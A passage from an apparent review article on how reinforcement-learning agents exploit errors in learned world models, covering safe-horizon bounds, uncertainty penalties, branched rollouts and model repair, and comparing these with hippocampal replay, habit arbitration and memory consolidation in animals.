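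In other words, π is better in reality but π′ is better in the model. The definition covers errors about the outcomes of actions and assumes that the rewards are correct.

Its main theorem is that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable in this sense. The only exceptions are models that assign every policy the same value and models that rank all policies in the same order as the real environment does. For any other model, an inverted pair exists as long as the agent can make small adjustments to its action probabilities in every direction. Such a pair still exists if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state.

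The proof considers small changes to the agent's policy. If the direction that increases expected reward fastest is the same in the model and the real environment at every policy, the two must rank all policies identically. If the directions differ at some policy, there is a change that raises expected reward in the model and lowers it in reality. A small step in that direction then gives a policy with a higher expected reward in the model, but a lower one in reality, than a small step the opposite way.

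A model can rank some policies in the wrong order without misleading an animal about which policy is best. Suppose an animal starts each trial at one of two junctions with equal probability, and the food is never on the left. A right turn leads to food 80% of the time at the first junction and 40% at the second, but the animal's model has these probabilities swapped. Turning right only at the first junction finds food on 40% of trials, and turning right only at the second finds it on 20%. The model ranks these two policies in the opposite order. But turning right at both junctions is the best policy in both the model and the real environment, so an animal that trained until it found the model's best policy would do as well as possible.

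An inverted pair may exist without training ever finding it, and the reward lost may be small if training does. The paper notes that small, rare inversions are unlikely to be a serious safety concern, and its proofs cover only environments with a finite number of states and actions. The VizDoom experiment is stronger evidence of danger because training produced policies that failed in the real game.

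### How far ahead can an agent safely plan?

The paper also considers only inversions large enough to matter, where one policy is better by more than a tolerance ε in the real environment and the other is better by more than ε in the model. This makes it possible to calculate a safe horizon, within which no such inversion can occur.

Let δ be the model's error, measured as the share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. The formula uses the largest such error over all states and actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

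H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon here means 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps for a discount factor γ of 0.9. It describes how far ahead rewards matter to the agent, not the length of its rollouts.

The formula comes from a limit on how far the model can misjudge any one policy. With a horizon of h, the misjudgement is at most

B = h − h / [1 + (h − 1)δ]

Suppose one policy is better than another by more than ε, but the model's estimates make it worse by more than ε. The model's errors on the two policies must then total more than 2ε. This is impossible if B is no larger than ε, and H is the horizon at which B equals ε.

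With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. With an error of 0.0001, it is (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101 steps. The model must be 100 times as accurate for the agent to plan about nine times as far ahead.

Dreamer 3's discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 333 steps. At the same tolerance, the formula would limit the largest error to about 0.000009. Even with a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible return, the error would have to stay below about 0.0003. These figures are only illustrative, since Dreamer 3's codes and tasks do not meet all the formula's assumptions.

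Because δ is the largest error anywhere, one badly wrong region removes the guarantee. A model of a huge maze might be perfect except that it treats one shut door as open. Its error at the door is 1, so the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 shrinks to two steps. The mistake would barely change the average error across the maze, so a test of average error could easily miss it. But a policy that scored well in the model by going through the door would send the agent there again and again, which is why the false door given high priority by gain and need is so dangerous.

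An agent may still succeed without the guarantee, because the formula describes the worst case and ordinary cases can be much better. The paper works through several pairs of models with a discount factor of 0.9, in a small environment where the policies differ only in how often they take one of two actions. One pair had a difference of 0.81 and an inversion of at most 0.66, while another had a smaller difference of 0.64 and an inversion of up to 4.35. In a third pair, one model was the other mixed with 30% uniform noise, and the two still ranked all of these policies in the same order. An error matters if it changes which policy looks better, and its size is only a rough guide to whether it will.

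### Errors in dynamics and errors in reward

A world model can be wrong about where an action leads or about how much reward it earns. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two by working out how much each can distort the estimated return of a policy:

return error ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn

C = γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))]

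Here ε_rew is the largest error in the predicted reward and ε_dyn is the largest error in the predicted next state. The three L terms are the most that the next state (L_f), the reward (L_r) and the chosen action (L_π) can change when their inputs change by one unit.

An error in the predicted reward affects only the step where it occurs, but an error in the predicted next state carries into every later prediction. The agent may also choose a different action in the wrong state, which takes the predictions further off course. With γ = 0.9, L_r = L_π = 1 and L_f = 0.5, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by 180. Lowering L_f to 0.4 reduces the dynamics multiplier to about 64. A world model whose predictions change less abruptly can therefore limit compounding, as long as it remains equally accurate.

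These multipliers are usually very loose upper limits. In all 525 of Timor and colleagues' tests, the error stayed within the limit, but it was typically about 65 times smaller. The formula does not apply if small differences between states grow faster than discounting shrinks them. It is better evidence for how dynamics errors spread than for how much damage they do in a particular agent.

Dynamics errors may also be harder to reduce. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues measured how each type of error fell as they added training data. The reward error was proportional to N^−0.96 and the dynamics error to N^−0.11, where N is the number of samples. Ten times as much data would cut the reward error by 89% but the dynamics error by only 22%. One likely reason is that a reward is a single number, whereas the next state consists of many. The size of the difference depends on the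 task and the networks, so it may not be the same for an agent that learns from video.

Reward errors are still dangerous if they are systematic. Timor and colleagues show that random errors with an average of zero do not change the expected direction of learning, and that their effect shrinks as the agent averages over more rollouts. Rollouts take little compute, but running more of them does not remove a bias that favours some actions over others, such as a consistent overestimate of their reward. A learned reward predictor is likely to introduce this kind of bias because it tends to make the same mistake whenever the policy returns to the same situation.

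## What protections do artificial agents already have?

Most protections either limit how many consecutive predictions the agent relies on or lower the value of predictions backed by little data. These protections don't correct the errors in the world model, but a smaller group of methods is designed to.

### Short rollouts from real states

In the late 2010s, agents that trained on learned models often began every rollout at the start of the task. Long tasks therefore needed long rollouts, and errors compounded. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separated rollout length from task length. Its agent, MBPO, repeatedly picks a random state from its stored real experience and runs the world model for a few steps from there under its current policy. It then trains the policy on these short branches. Dyna is the special case in which each branch is one step long. Dreamer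 3 similarly imagines 16 steps from a stored moment.

To find out how long the branches should be, Janner and colleagues worked out how far the real return could fall below the return on the branches. Their limit can be rearranged as

shortfall ≤ 2 r_max / (1 − γ) × [γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m]

Here k is the length of a branch, r_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor. ε_m is the model's error per step under the current policy, and ε_π measures how far that policy has moved from the one that collected the data. As branches get longer, the first term shrinks because the current policy has more time to leave the states the old one visited, while the second term grows because each extra step adds another prediction.

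Adding a step to a branch of length k is worthwhile as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than the model error, ε_m. Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε_π is 0.1. The best length is then 11 steps if ε_m is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05. If ε_m is above 0.1, the agent should not use the model.

An earlier version of the limit did not account for how well a model predicts after the policy changes, and it always gave a best branch length of zero. The case for branching therefore depends on measurements by Janner and colleagues, who trained models on different amounts of data and tracked their errors as the policy changed. The errors grew more slowly in models trained on more data, which can justify branches longer than zero.

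Branching relies on the model being accurate near the stored states and on the branches staying near them. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that longer branches can drift further from the real data, and adapts rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable. But a short branch doesn't help if the error is right next to a real state, because an agent that has stood beside the false door can go through it in one simulated step.

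Very short branches can instead make an agent shortsighted if it counts only the reward inside them, as *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows for the extreme case. MBPO and Dreamer avoid this by learning to estimate the reward that comes after a branch ends, but this brings back the risk that the agent overrates the branch's final state.

### Replanning after every real step

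An agent can also limit the effect of prediction errors when it acts. In model predictive control, it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. A slightly wrong prediction then affects one move, because the next plan starts from the agent's actual state.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) is a planner of this kind. It takes five action sequences from a learned policy, runs each through the world model, and adjusts the actions slightly to raise the predicted return. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again, using a little of the old plan as a starting point.

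They then checked for model exploitation by comparing predicted returns with actual ones. The test used a version built on Dreamer, with a 15-step planning horizon and no uncertainty penalty. The task was Acrobot Swingup, in which a simulated two-link arm must swing upright. Across three training runs with ten test episodes each, they describe the gap as "quite small" and plot it without giving a number. They suggest that the short horizon and replanning keep it small, but this is a guess because they did not measure the gap for the same agent without replanning. Results from one task are also weak evidence about other environments.

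Replanning works best against errors that the next observation exposes. But it does not correct the model, so if the model stays the same, an agent that has just bumped into the shut door will plan to go through it again, as would a spacetime attractor with the wrong connections. Replanning also comes too late if the first action is irreversible. Planning further ahead does not always help either. In some tasks, Dream-MPC did worse with a longer horizon, possibly because the model was inaccurate that far ahead.

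### Ensembles and the uncertainty penalty

An ensemble is a set of networks trained to predict the same thing from different random samples of the agent's data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful but can easily differ elsewhere, so their disagreement gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Disagreement between networks is different from randomness in the environment. If a monster fires half the time, well-trained networks should all predict a 50% chance. But if the agent has never seen the monster, one network might predict 10% and another 90%.

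MBPO picks a network from its ensemble at random for each simulated step, so a policy that relies on an error in one network will soon get its predictions from another. Janner and colleagues concluded that combining an ensemble with short branches was enough to prevent model exploitation in their tasks.

MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the agent avoid uncertain predictions. It was designed for offline learning, in which an agent has only recordings, as Dreamer 4 did. According to Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, this kind of pessimism is the typical response to model exploitation. MOPO trains its policy on

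penalised reward = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty, and the weight λ sets how cautious the agent is.

If λ is 2, an unfamiliar route with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. A familiar route with a predicted reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 5.6, so the agent takes it. If λ were below about 1.4, the agent would take the unfamiliar route. Designers cannot find the right λ from scores in the model, just as Ha and Schmidhuber could not find the best temperature that way.

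MOReL, also from 2020, stops the rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold, so the policy cannot collect any reward predicted beyond that point. Under MOPO, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty. If the model predicted a reward of 20 for the unfamiliar route, the route would score 14 after the penalty and be chosen. MOReL's cut-off rules the route out whatever its predicted reward. But it treats all predictions with uncertainty below the threshold as equally reliable, so the policy can still exploit errors in those predictions.

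| Route | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score with a penalty weight of 2 | Result with a cut-off at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 3 | 4 | Rollout stops |
| Familiar | 6 | 0.2 | 5.6 | Counts as 6 |
| Unfamiliar, but every network makes the same error | 10 | 0 | 10 | Counts as 10 |

Both methods fail in the last row. If all the recordings date from before someone locked a door, every network learns that the door opens and predicts the same reward behind it. Their disagreement is zero, so there is no penalty, and the agent heads for the locked door with a score of 10. Adding more networks does not help if they all learn from the same outdated data. Networks with the same design might also fill a gap in the data in the same wrong way.

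This example is hypothetical, but a study by Spieler and Behnke suggests that disagreement tracks error only partly. They tested an ensemble of five value networks on a task in which a simulated dog has to run. Episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the error in the values, at 0.46 to 0.68. It is therefore a useful warning, but the networks can still agree on a wrong estimate.

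### What pessimism costs

A penalty for uncertainty also applies to unfamiliar actions that would have worked. In one experiment, Spieler and Behnke trained TD-MPC2, an existing agent that also replans at every step, without such a penalty and added one only at test time. The average return on eight tasks for a simulated humanoid robot fell from 761 to 166.

Nearly all of the loss came from one task, Reach, in which the robot has to touch a point with its left hand. Its return fell from 5,037 to 399, while the other seven tasks changed much less. Reach has by far the highest returns, which may explain the drop. The penalty multiplies the spread of the value estimates by their average, so estimates ten times as large would produce a penalty a hundred times as large. Spieler and Behnke did not test this explanation.

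The same penalty gave mixed results in BMPC, a related agent with more accurate values. Its score on Reach fell from 4,125 to 2,279, but five of the other seven tasks improved, so a penalty weight that suits one task can hurt performance on another.

Pessimism limits learning over time if the agent is still collecting data. A cautious policy keeps to places where the model is already good, so the agent never gathers the data that would improve the model elsewhere. Ordinary Dyna-Q missed the new path in Sutton's shortcut experiment for the same reason.

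Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, address this with RECON, an agent that learns to imitate expert demonstrations. It has two policies that share a world model. The main policy pays a penalty for uncertainty. The explorer earns a bonus for it, but only where the main policy could recover:

main reward = D − 10 U

explorer reward = D + 10 U G

D is how much the behaviour resembles the expert's, U is the ensemble's disagreement, and G is recoverability, which runs from 0 to 1. To estimate G, the agent runs the main policy for five more simulated steps from the last state of an imagined exploration. G is high if the behaviour looks expert-like again near the end of those steps. The agent therefore gets almost no bonus for an uncertain state it can't recover from.

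During training, the explorer controls 150 steps of a 500-step episode, in short bursts, and the main policy controls the rest. Only the main policy runs in the final test. The comparison agent, CMIL, has the same cautious objective but no explorer, so the two agents differ mainly in the data they collect.

The success rate rose from 41.3% to 100% in a navigation task called PointMaze, and from 30% to 70% in a task where a robot arm closes a tap. It fell from 75% to 70% in a task where the arm presses a handle, and both agents nearly always failed at a hammering task. These are averages over three training runs, so the small differences mean little. When the researchers removed recoverability and rewarded uncertainty alone, later performance got worse, most clearly in PointMaze and a walking task. This suggests that the explorer benefits from being selective.

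RECON answers the objection only for agents that can still act in the real environment. It also estimates recoverability with the world model, which is least reliable in the states the explorer seeks out. Predicted recoverability matched actual recovery well in real rollouts, but if the model wrongly predicted a way back from the edge of a staircase, the explorer would earn a bonus for sending the robot there.

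### Repairing the model from judgements of realism

RENEW, the method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose, corrects the model without collecting new demonstrations. It depends on the fact that people can often see that a simulated event is impossible even if they could not perform the task themselves. A labeller compares two rollouts and picks the more realistic one. The training rule treats the world model's own probabilities as a prediction of that choice:

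P(labeller prefers A to B) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

Here p(A) is the probability the model gives to the events in rollout A. Suppose the model gives an agent that walks into a wall a 0.8 probability of passing through and a 0.2 probability of stopping. The formula then predicts an 80% chance that the labeller will find passing through more realistic. If the labeller picks stopping, training shifts probability from passing through to stopping.

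The wording of the question can affect which rollout a person chooses. Suppose two rollouts have the same start and goal, but one takes seven steps around a wall and the other takes three steps through it. A person asked which is better at the task may choose the faster one, which would reward the error that the policy exploits. Asking which is more realistic avoids this, because the person will reject the rollout that goes through the wall.

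To limit the number of labels it needs, RENEW collects them where the predictions of three models differ most. It starts more rollouts from those states, collects labels, updates the models and measures the differences again. In 10 by 10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same number of labels from randomly chosen states. The advantage was smaller in 20 by 20 mazes, where RENEW reached 94.9% and random selection reached 93.2%.

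Choosing which states to query can also keep new labels from making the model worse. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 labels from randomly chosen states left the model slightly worse than before, while RENEW improved it. One possible reason is that random choice leads to many updates on transitions the model already predicted correctly, and overwrites some of those correct predictions. In two simple control tasks with continuous movement, random choice did better when each query compared two predictions, while RENEW did better when each compared eight. Comparing eight left far fewer training updates for the same number of labels.

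Bhamidipaty and colleagues used a program instead of people to label predictions in their experiments. It compared each prediction with the true next state and preferred the closer one. If a model predicts that an agent will walk through a door that is actually locked, the program can detect the error, but a person watching the rollout would see an ordinary open door and find it realistic. Human labels should therefore work better for impossible events than for outdated facts. RENEW may also miss errors that all three models share, since it relies on disagreement between them.

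The researchers also did not train a policy on the repaired models, so they measured the models' accuracy but not whether a policy would exploit the remaining errors. About 3% of transitions in the 10 by 10 mazes were still wrong. Under the safe-horizon formula in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, one badly wrong transition is enough to remove the guarantee.

Labels are also a slow way to build a model from scratch. It took about a million of them to match or beat a model that learned from 1,000 observed transitions. They make more sense for repairing a model that is already mostly right.

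### Do the protections work in large video models?

Most of these methods were first tested on small models. Robotics researchers now train policies inside video generators with billions of parameters, which predict what a robot's camera will show after each series of actions. These models can produce a convincing video of a robot grasping an object when the same actions would miss it in reality. A second network, the reward model, then scores the video as a success.

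Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, adapted the uncertainty penalty to a generator with about 5 billion parameters. Instead of an ensemble, they trained one extra network to estimate how far each eight-frame clip departs from reality. They had the generator predict clips from recorded actions and compared these with the real footage on visual content, depth, motion and image quality. The extra network learned to predict the combined error without seeing the real footage, so it can score imagined clips during training. The policy then receives

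adjusted reward = (1 − α H) × reward

where H is the estimated error, from 0 to 1, and α is the strength of the penalty.

This approach could catch some errors that ensemble members would share, because the extra network learns from measured mistakes instead of disagreement. However, it learns only from recorded actions, and a policy in training may try others. The penalty is also mild. With α at 0.3, a completely false success still earns 70% of its reward, while a correctly predicted failure earns nothing.

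On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the penalty raised the success rate from 69.2% to 77.2% in tasks about spatial arrangement and from 49.6% to 52.2% in tasks about handling different objects. It lowered the rate from 64.0% to 61.6% in tasks with different goals. As with MOPO, the best strength varied by task. Raising α to 1 brought the rate for different goals up to 66.2%, but the milder setting worked best for the other two groups. Chen, Liu and colleagues explain that too strong a penalty discards experience that is still useful despite flaws in the picture.

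A sharp picture does not indicate an accurate prediction. People looked at 50 clips and marked 18 as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one accurate clip, the extra network would rank them correctly about 94% of the time. Ranking by image quality alone would be correct only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers also tried the method on a real robot, with 20 attempts at each of two tasks. Successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 (67.5% to 80%), which is promising but too small a difference to be firm evidence.

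In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a version of branched rollouts in a video model. They started some rollouts near critical moments, especially those where the current policy had failed, so the model did not have to predict the events leading up to them. They collected 1,500 trajectories with the original policy and trained in imagination. Partway through training, they returned to the real environment to collect 1,000 more with the improved policy, which they used to update the world model.

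Starting from one demonstration per task, WoVR raised the average success rate on four groups of LIBERO tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these measures, reached 50.9% with the same amount of real data. In the group with the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the original 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%. WoVR also uses a better video generator than WMPO, so the branched starts or the update alone cannot explain its gain over WMPO.

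Comparing the two papers suggests that the update matters. When Chen, Liu and colleagues reran WoVR with a world model that they trained only once, it averaged 60.9% on three of the groups. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the full method averaged 80.8% on the same three, from a nearly identical starting point. The rerun differed in other ways too, including a fixed limit of 200 training steps, so the update may explain only part of the difference. The update also requires the robot to make a thousand more real attempts, which designers hope to avoid by training in imagination.

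## What limits the harm a wrong internal map can do to an animal?

An animal collects new data whenever it moves, unlike an agent that trains only in imagination, so finding a door shut should correct its map. Its brain may also limit the damage by running simulations that are too short or too few to run into many of the map's errors, falling back on habit when planning looks unreliable, or keeping doubtful lessons out of long-term memory. An experiment can show that one of these mechanisms exists without showing that it makes an animal rely less on a mistake.

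### Replay around new barriers

In a 2022 experiment, Widloski and Foster repeatedly changed the layout of an arena, so rats could easily have confused an old layout with a new one. The arena was 90 centimetres square and had 12 slots for see-through barriers. For most sessions, the researchers filled six slots in a new arrangement, one of 924 possible, and some rats went through more than 90 sessions.

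To test whether replay matched the current barriers, the researchers broke each replay into short movements. A movement scored high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it headed straight at one. They then scored the same replays against each of the other 923 barrier arrangements. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the score for the actual arrangement was above the 95th percentile of the alternatives, compared with the one or two sessions expected by chance. The effect appeared early in each session and extended almost 18 centimetres from the barriers.

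The researchers also measured the typical delay between one position becoming active and another, without first picking out replays. The delay was longer if a barrier stood between the two positions. This analysis used ten times as many spikes as the replays alone, so the barriers shaped most of the activity the researchers examined from periods when the rats were still.

The place fields changed much less. Between consecutive sessions, 58% of single-cell comparisons counted as stable, as did 87% of comparisons of the whole population's activity at a given location. Fields were least stable near barriers that had moved. The rats therefore kept most of their map of places while replay followed new routes through it.

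Gao (2023), in *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, shows how exploration could produce this. Cells that fire together as the animal explores become more strongly connected:

new Jᵢⱼ = Jᵢⱼ + α (rᵢ rⱼ − Jᵢⱼ)

In one model of replay, if a new wall stops two cells from firing together, the connection between them shrinks by a fixed fraction, the learning rate, at each update. With a learning rate of 0.1, about 35% of the connection is left after ten updates and 12% after twenty. At rest, activity spreads along the strong connections, so replay goes around the wall. However, the model builds in part of this result by assuming that each cell's firing already depends on the walking distance around walls, and most of the place fields that Widloski and Foster recorded did not change with the layout.

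The correction was also incomplete, because some replays still went through barriers. Widloski and Foster simulated a network whose connections mixed the old layout with the new one. Most of its replays went around the new barrier, but a small fraction crossed it, so the crossings in real replays may come from traces of earlier mazes. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* similarly reports that rats replayed a detour during rest even when they could no longer reach it. Such replays may preserve a memory that could become useful again, but they do harm if they also raise the value of a route that no longer exists.

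These recordings are good evidence that experience corrects the model used in replay, but weaker evidence that the corrected replay guided the rats around barriers, since a rat could also see or touch a barrier on its way.

### Doors that look the same when locked

Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, removed the visible cue by using doors that looked and felt the same, locked or unlocked, until the rat pushed them. Five rats foraged in four boxes arranged in a square and connected by these swinging doors. A bell signalled which box would have food next. All the doors were unlocked for the first two sessions. For the next two, the researchers either locked one door in both directions or made all four doors one-way, and then they unlocked everything again.

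The rats began pushing less on the locked doors within about six minutes, the first quarter of a session. This is direct evidence that animals stop relying on an outdated part of their map after testing it. But the firing of their place cells did not reflect the change. When one door was locked, only 13 of 261 place cells changed their firing in a pattern that fitted the lock, no more than had changed between the two sessions with all doors open.

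Place fields were also mostly stable in Widloski and Foster's barrier experiment, so the two results may not conflict. The barriers changed the order in which the cells fired at rest, but Duvelle and colleagues recorded too few cells at once to decode replay. The connections between place cells might store knowledge of the doors, in which case only firing sequences would reveal it. Duvelle and colleagues also suggest that other regions, including CA3 and the prefrontal cortex, could store it.

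Bakermans and colleagues looked for indirect signs of replay in the same recordings. They found that cells that fired outside their usual fields while the rat sat at a locked door were more likely to gain new place fields afterwards. This suggests that replay helped add the lock to the map. They call the result suggestive because spikes outside a cell's usual field are weaker evidence of replay than a decoded path.

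Animals that learn from experience can miss improvements in options they have learned to avoid. In the last session, all the doors were open again, but the rats still pushed less on those that had been locked. Sutton's Dyna-Q agent missed its new shortcut for the same reason, and exploration would help in both cases. Antonov and Dayan have extended the theory of gain and need so that replay can favour an uncertain action for what the animal might learn from it, but this prediction about replay in uncertain environments still needs testing.

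Experience also corrects small errors as the animal walks. Animals track their position partly by adding up their own movements, and the errors accumulate. According to Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, contact with a boundary can correct this drift in grid cells. This correction is unavailable during replay, because the animal touches no wall. Bakermans and colleagues found in simulations that repeating the replay can partly make up for this. Each replay misplaced things by a different random amount, so averaging across replays greatly reduced how far the simulated animal missed its home. Averaging nine independent errors would cut the typical error to a third, but it would not correct an error that every replay shares, such as treating a locked door as open.

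### Short simulations and weak search

An error in the map can affect a simulation only if the simulated path reaches it. A ripple lasts about a tenth of a second, long enough for a replay to cover 80 centimetres at 8 metres per second, the median replay speed on Davidson and colleagues' long track. Theta sweeps in an open arena averaged 27 centimetres. They start near the animal, so it can soon check the ground they covered.

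This limit is looser for replay than for sweeps. Long replays continue across several ripples, and Widloski and Foster found others without a ripple. A series of short replays can also spread an error if they perform value backups. Ten replays of 80 centimetres each could spread the value of a false door over 8 metres.

The map's structure might slow the spread of errors. Jeffery argues that the brain's map is a mosaic of fragments, and in the detour study, replay tended to stay on one track and avoid crossing corners. An error in one fragment might then have less influence on the others. But Gupta and colleagues' rats did replay shortcuts between the two sides of a maze, so replay can cross between fragments.

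Another argument is based on how many options the brain compares. When several routes are equally good, the one that looks best is the one with the error most in its favor, as with the 100 equally good policies. The table again assumes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Routes compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
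| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A rat that considers two routes will, on average, be misled less by errors in its map than an optimiser that compares a million, but it will also miss more good routes.

The harm also depends on how the animal generates the options it simulates. The network of Jensen and colleagues draws its imagined moves from its own policy and imagines at most eight in a row. Suppose the route with the highest predicted reward runs through a door that doesn't exist, and reaching it takes three unusual turns, each of which the animal would take one time in ten. Only one simulation in a thousand would reach the door, whereas a planner that searched every route for the highest predicted reward would choose that route. Simulations based on habit mostly cover places the animal visits, where experience has had the most chance to correct the map.

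This protection could weaken if replay trains lasting habits, as simulated experience does in Dyna. Each successful simulation would then make similar ones more likely, as in Dreamer, and the animal's policy could gradually shift towards an error.

The harm also depends on how the brain selects replays. Selecting them by gain and need would favour paths through a false door in the map, while replaying random or familiar paths would not. Whether weak search protects the animal therefore depends on what the brain replays first, which is still unsettled.

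This argument rests on how search works. Researchers have used recordings to measure the length and content of simulations, but the recordings do not show that keeping simulations short reduces animals' mistakes. To test that, researchers could teach animals a map with a known error, then vary how much the animals simulate before a choice.

### Handing control to habit

A wrong map does less damage if the animal does not always follow it. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan linked model-based planning to the prefrontal cortex and model-free habit to the dorsolateral striatum. They proposed that each system estimates what an action is worth and how uncertain that estimate is, and that the more certain system gets control.

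Planning requires less experience than habit, because one discovery about a corridor improves every plan that passes through it, but it takes much more calculation. Suppose the system with the less uncertain estimate controls each choice. In a new maze, the planner's estimate for a turn might have a standard deviation of 2 and the habit system's a standard deviation of 5, so planning controls the choice. After hundreds of runs, the figures might be 1 and 0.5, and habit would control it instead.

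Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) scanned people's brains as they made choices, looking for a process that arbitrates between planning and habit. In their computational model, each system's reliability depended on its recent prediction errors. Errors about which state came next lowered the planner's reliability, and errors about the reward lowered the habit system's. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front and side of the brain, tracked the reliability of both systems. The results also suggested that arbitration works by adjusting the habit system's influence when planning should guide the choice.

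Later work supports parts of this account. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, a follow-up by the same research group, found both reliability signals in the same region, whose activity most closely tracked whichever system was more reliable at the time. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reproduced the two kinds of surprise signal in 28 people. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, activity related to weighing social against individual learning overlapped with the area Lee and colleagues had identified, so the process may not be specific to planning and habit.

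Brain scans show only that activity correlates with reliability. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) instead disrupted the region directly. Disrupting the right side made people rely more on model-free control, while disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory. This shows that the prefrontal cortex contributes to the balance between model-based and model-free control, but the disruption may have damaged planning itself and left the judgement of reliability intact. It also targeted a different part of the prefrontal cortex from the one in Lee and colleagues' account.

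A rival explanation for switching to habit is that it saves effort. Kool and colleagues (2018) emphasise that planning takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value. A person might therefore abandon an accurate plan because it is too much work, or persist with a bad one because a lot is at stake. If effort drives the switch, it protects against a wrong map only by accident.

Even a switch that assigns control based on uncertainty can fail. Suppose a door has always opened, and someone locks it overnight. The planner's recent predictions were all correct, so its estimated uncertainty is low, like that of an ensemble trained on outdated data. It keeps control and sends the animal to the door. When the animal hits the locked door, the prediction error lowers the planner's estimated reliability, but the animal has already made the trip.

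Habit may then do no better than planning. The habit system learned its values when the door was open, and if replay trained it, some of those values came from the same map. Switching control from planning to habit helps most when the two systems have learned from different evidence.

The imaging experiments also varied how predictable the consequences of a choice were, which is different from giving people a false map. A person who knows that a turn leads to food half the time has an accurate map, even though the outcome is unpredictable. Good evidence supports arbitration by reliability as a description of how people balance planning and habit, but the idea that it protects against confident errors is an inference.

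### Keeping errors out of long-term memory

A mistake may last longer once it has spread beyond the hippocampus. During systems consolidation, the neocortex (the brain's large outer layer) gradually takes over memories first stored in the hippocampus, probably with the help of replay. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, argue that the brain should stop this transfer before it is complete.

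One model of memory has a teacher, a notebook and a student. The teacher represents the environment and produces examples that mix a real pattern with noise. The notebook represents the hippocampus and stores each example immediately. It then reactivates the examples to train the student, which represents the neocortex and learns slowly. With enough repetition, the student learns the noise as well as the pattern, and its predictions about new cases get worse.

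A version with a single connection shows why. Let the connection's correct strength be a random number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The stored examples suggest a strength that differs from it by random noise with variance v. If the student starts at zero and moves a fraction f of the way to the suggested strength, then

expected squared error = (1 − f)² + f² v

which is lowest when

f = 1 / (1 + v)

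Without noise, the student should copy the notebook completely. If the pattern is four times as strong as the noise (v = 0.25), the student should go 80% of the way to a complete copy. If the noise is 20 times as strong as the pattern, it should go only about 5% of the way, because a complete copy would give an error of 20, compared with 1 for learning nothing.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 examples and a student with 100 inputs. More replay always helped when the teacher was perfectly predictable, but with some noise, the student's predictions improved and then got worse. They propose that transfer to the neocortex stops when predictions would start to worsen, while the hippocampus keeps the details. In their example, a girl spends a day at a lake, and her neocortex should learn that strawberries taste sweet, but not that they match the colour of her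 father's shirt.

The theory could explain why hippocampal damage sometimes erases recent memories more than old ones and sometimes erases both equally. Only predictable memories would have moved from the hippocampus to the neocortex. But nobody has a good way to measure how predictable the material in those experiments was, and Sun and colleagues call the match inconclusive. They also do not specify how the brain would know when to stop moving memories. A computer can test the student on examples it held back, but they doubt that the brain does this. The speed of early learning might serve as a rougher guide.

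This filter would remove coincidences, along with relationships that the student cannot represent or whose causes it cannot observe, because the student cannot distinguish these from noise. However, a reliable fact that has gone out of date would still get through. For example, if a door opened on every past visit, its opening was perfectly predictable, so the neocortex should learn it in full. The model's notebook replays only stored experiences. If the hippocampus also constructs routes, the student could learn from events that never happened, unless reality monitoring separates constructed routes from stored experiences.

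*Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2024) proposes a simpler filter. Long-term memory changes only if short-term memory already contains something similar, so a lesson usually has to recur before it becomes permanent. For example, if a quarter of all lessons are reliable, and the filter lets through half of these but only 5% of the rest, about 77% of the lessons that reach long-term memory are reliable.

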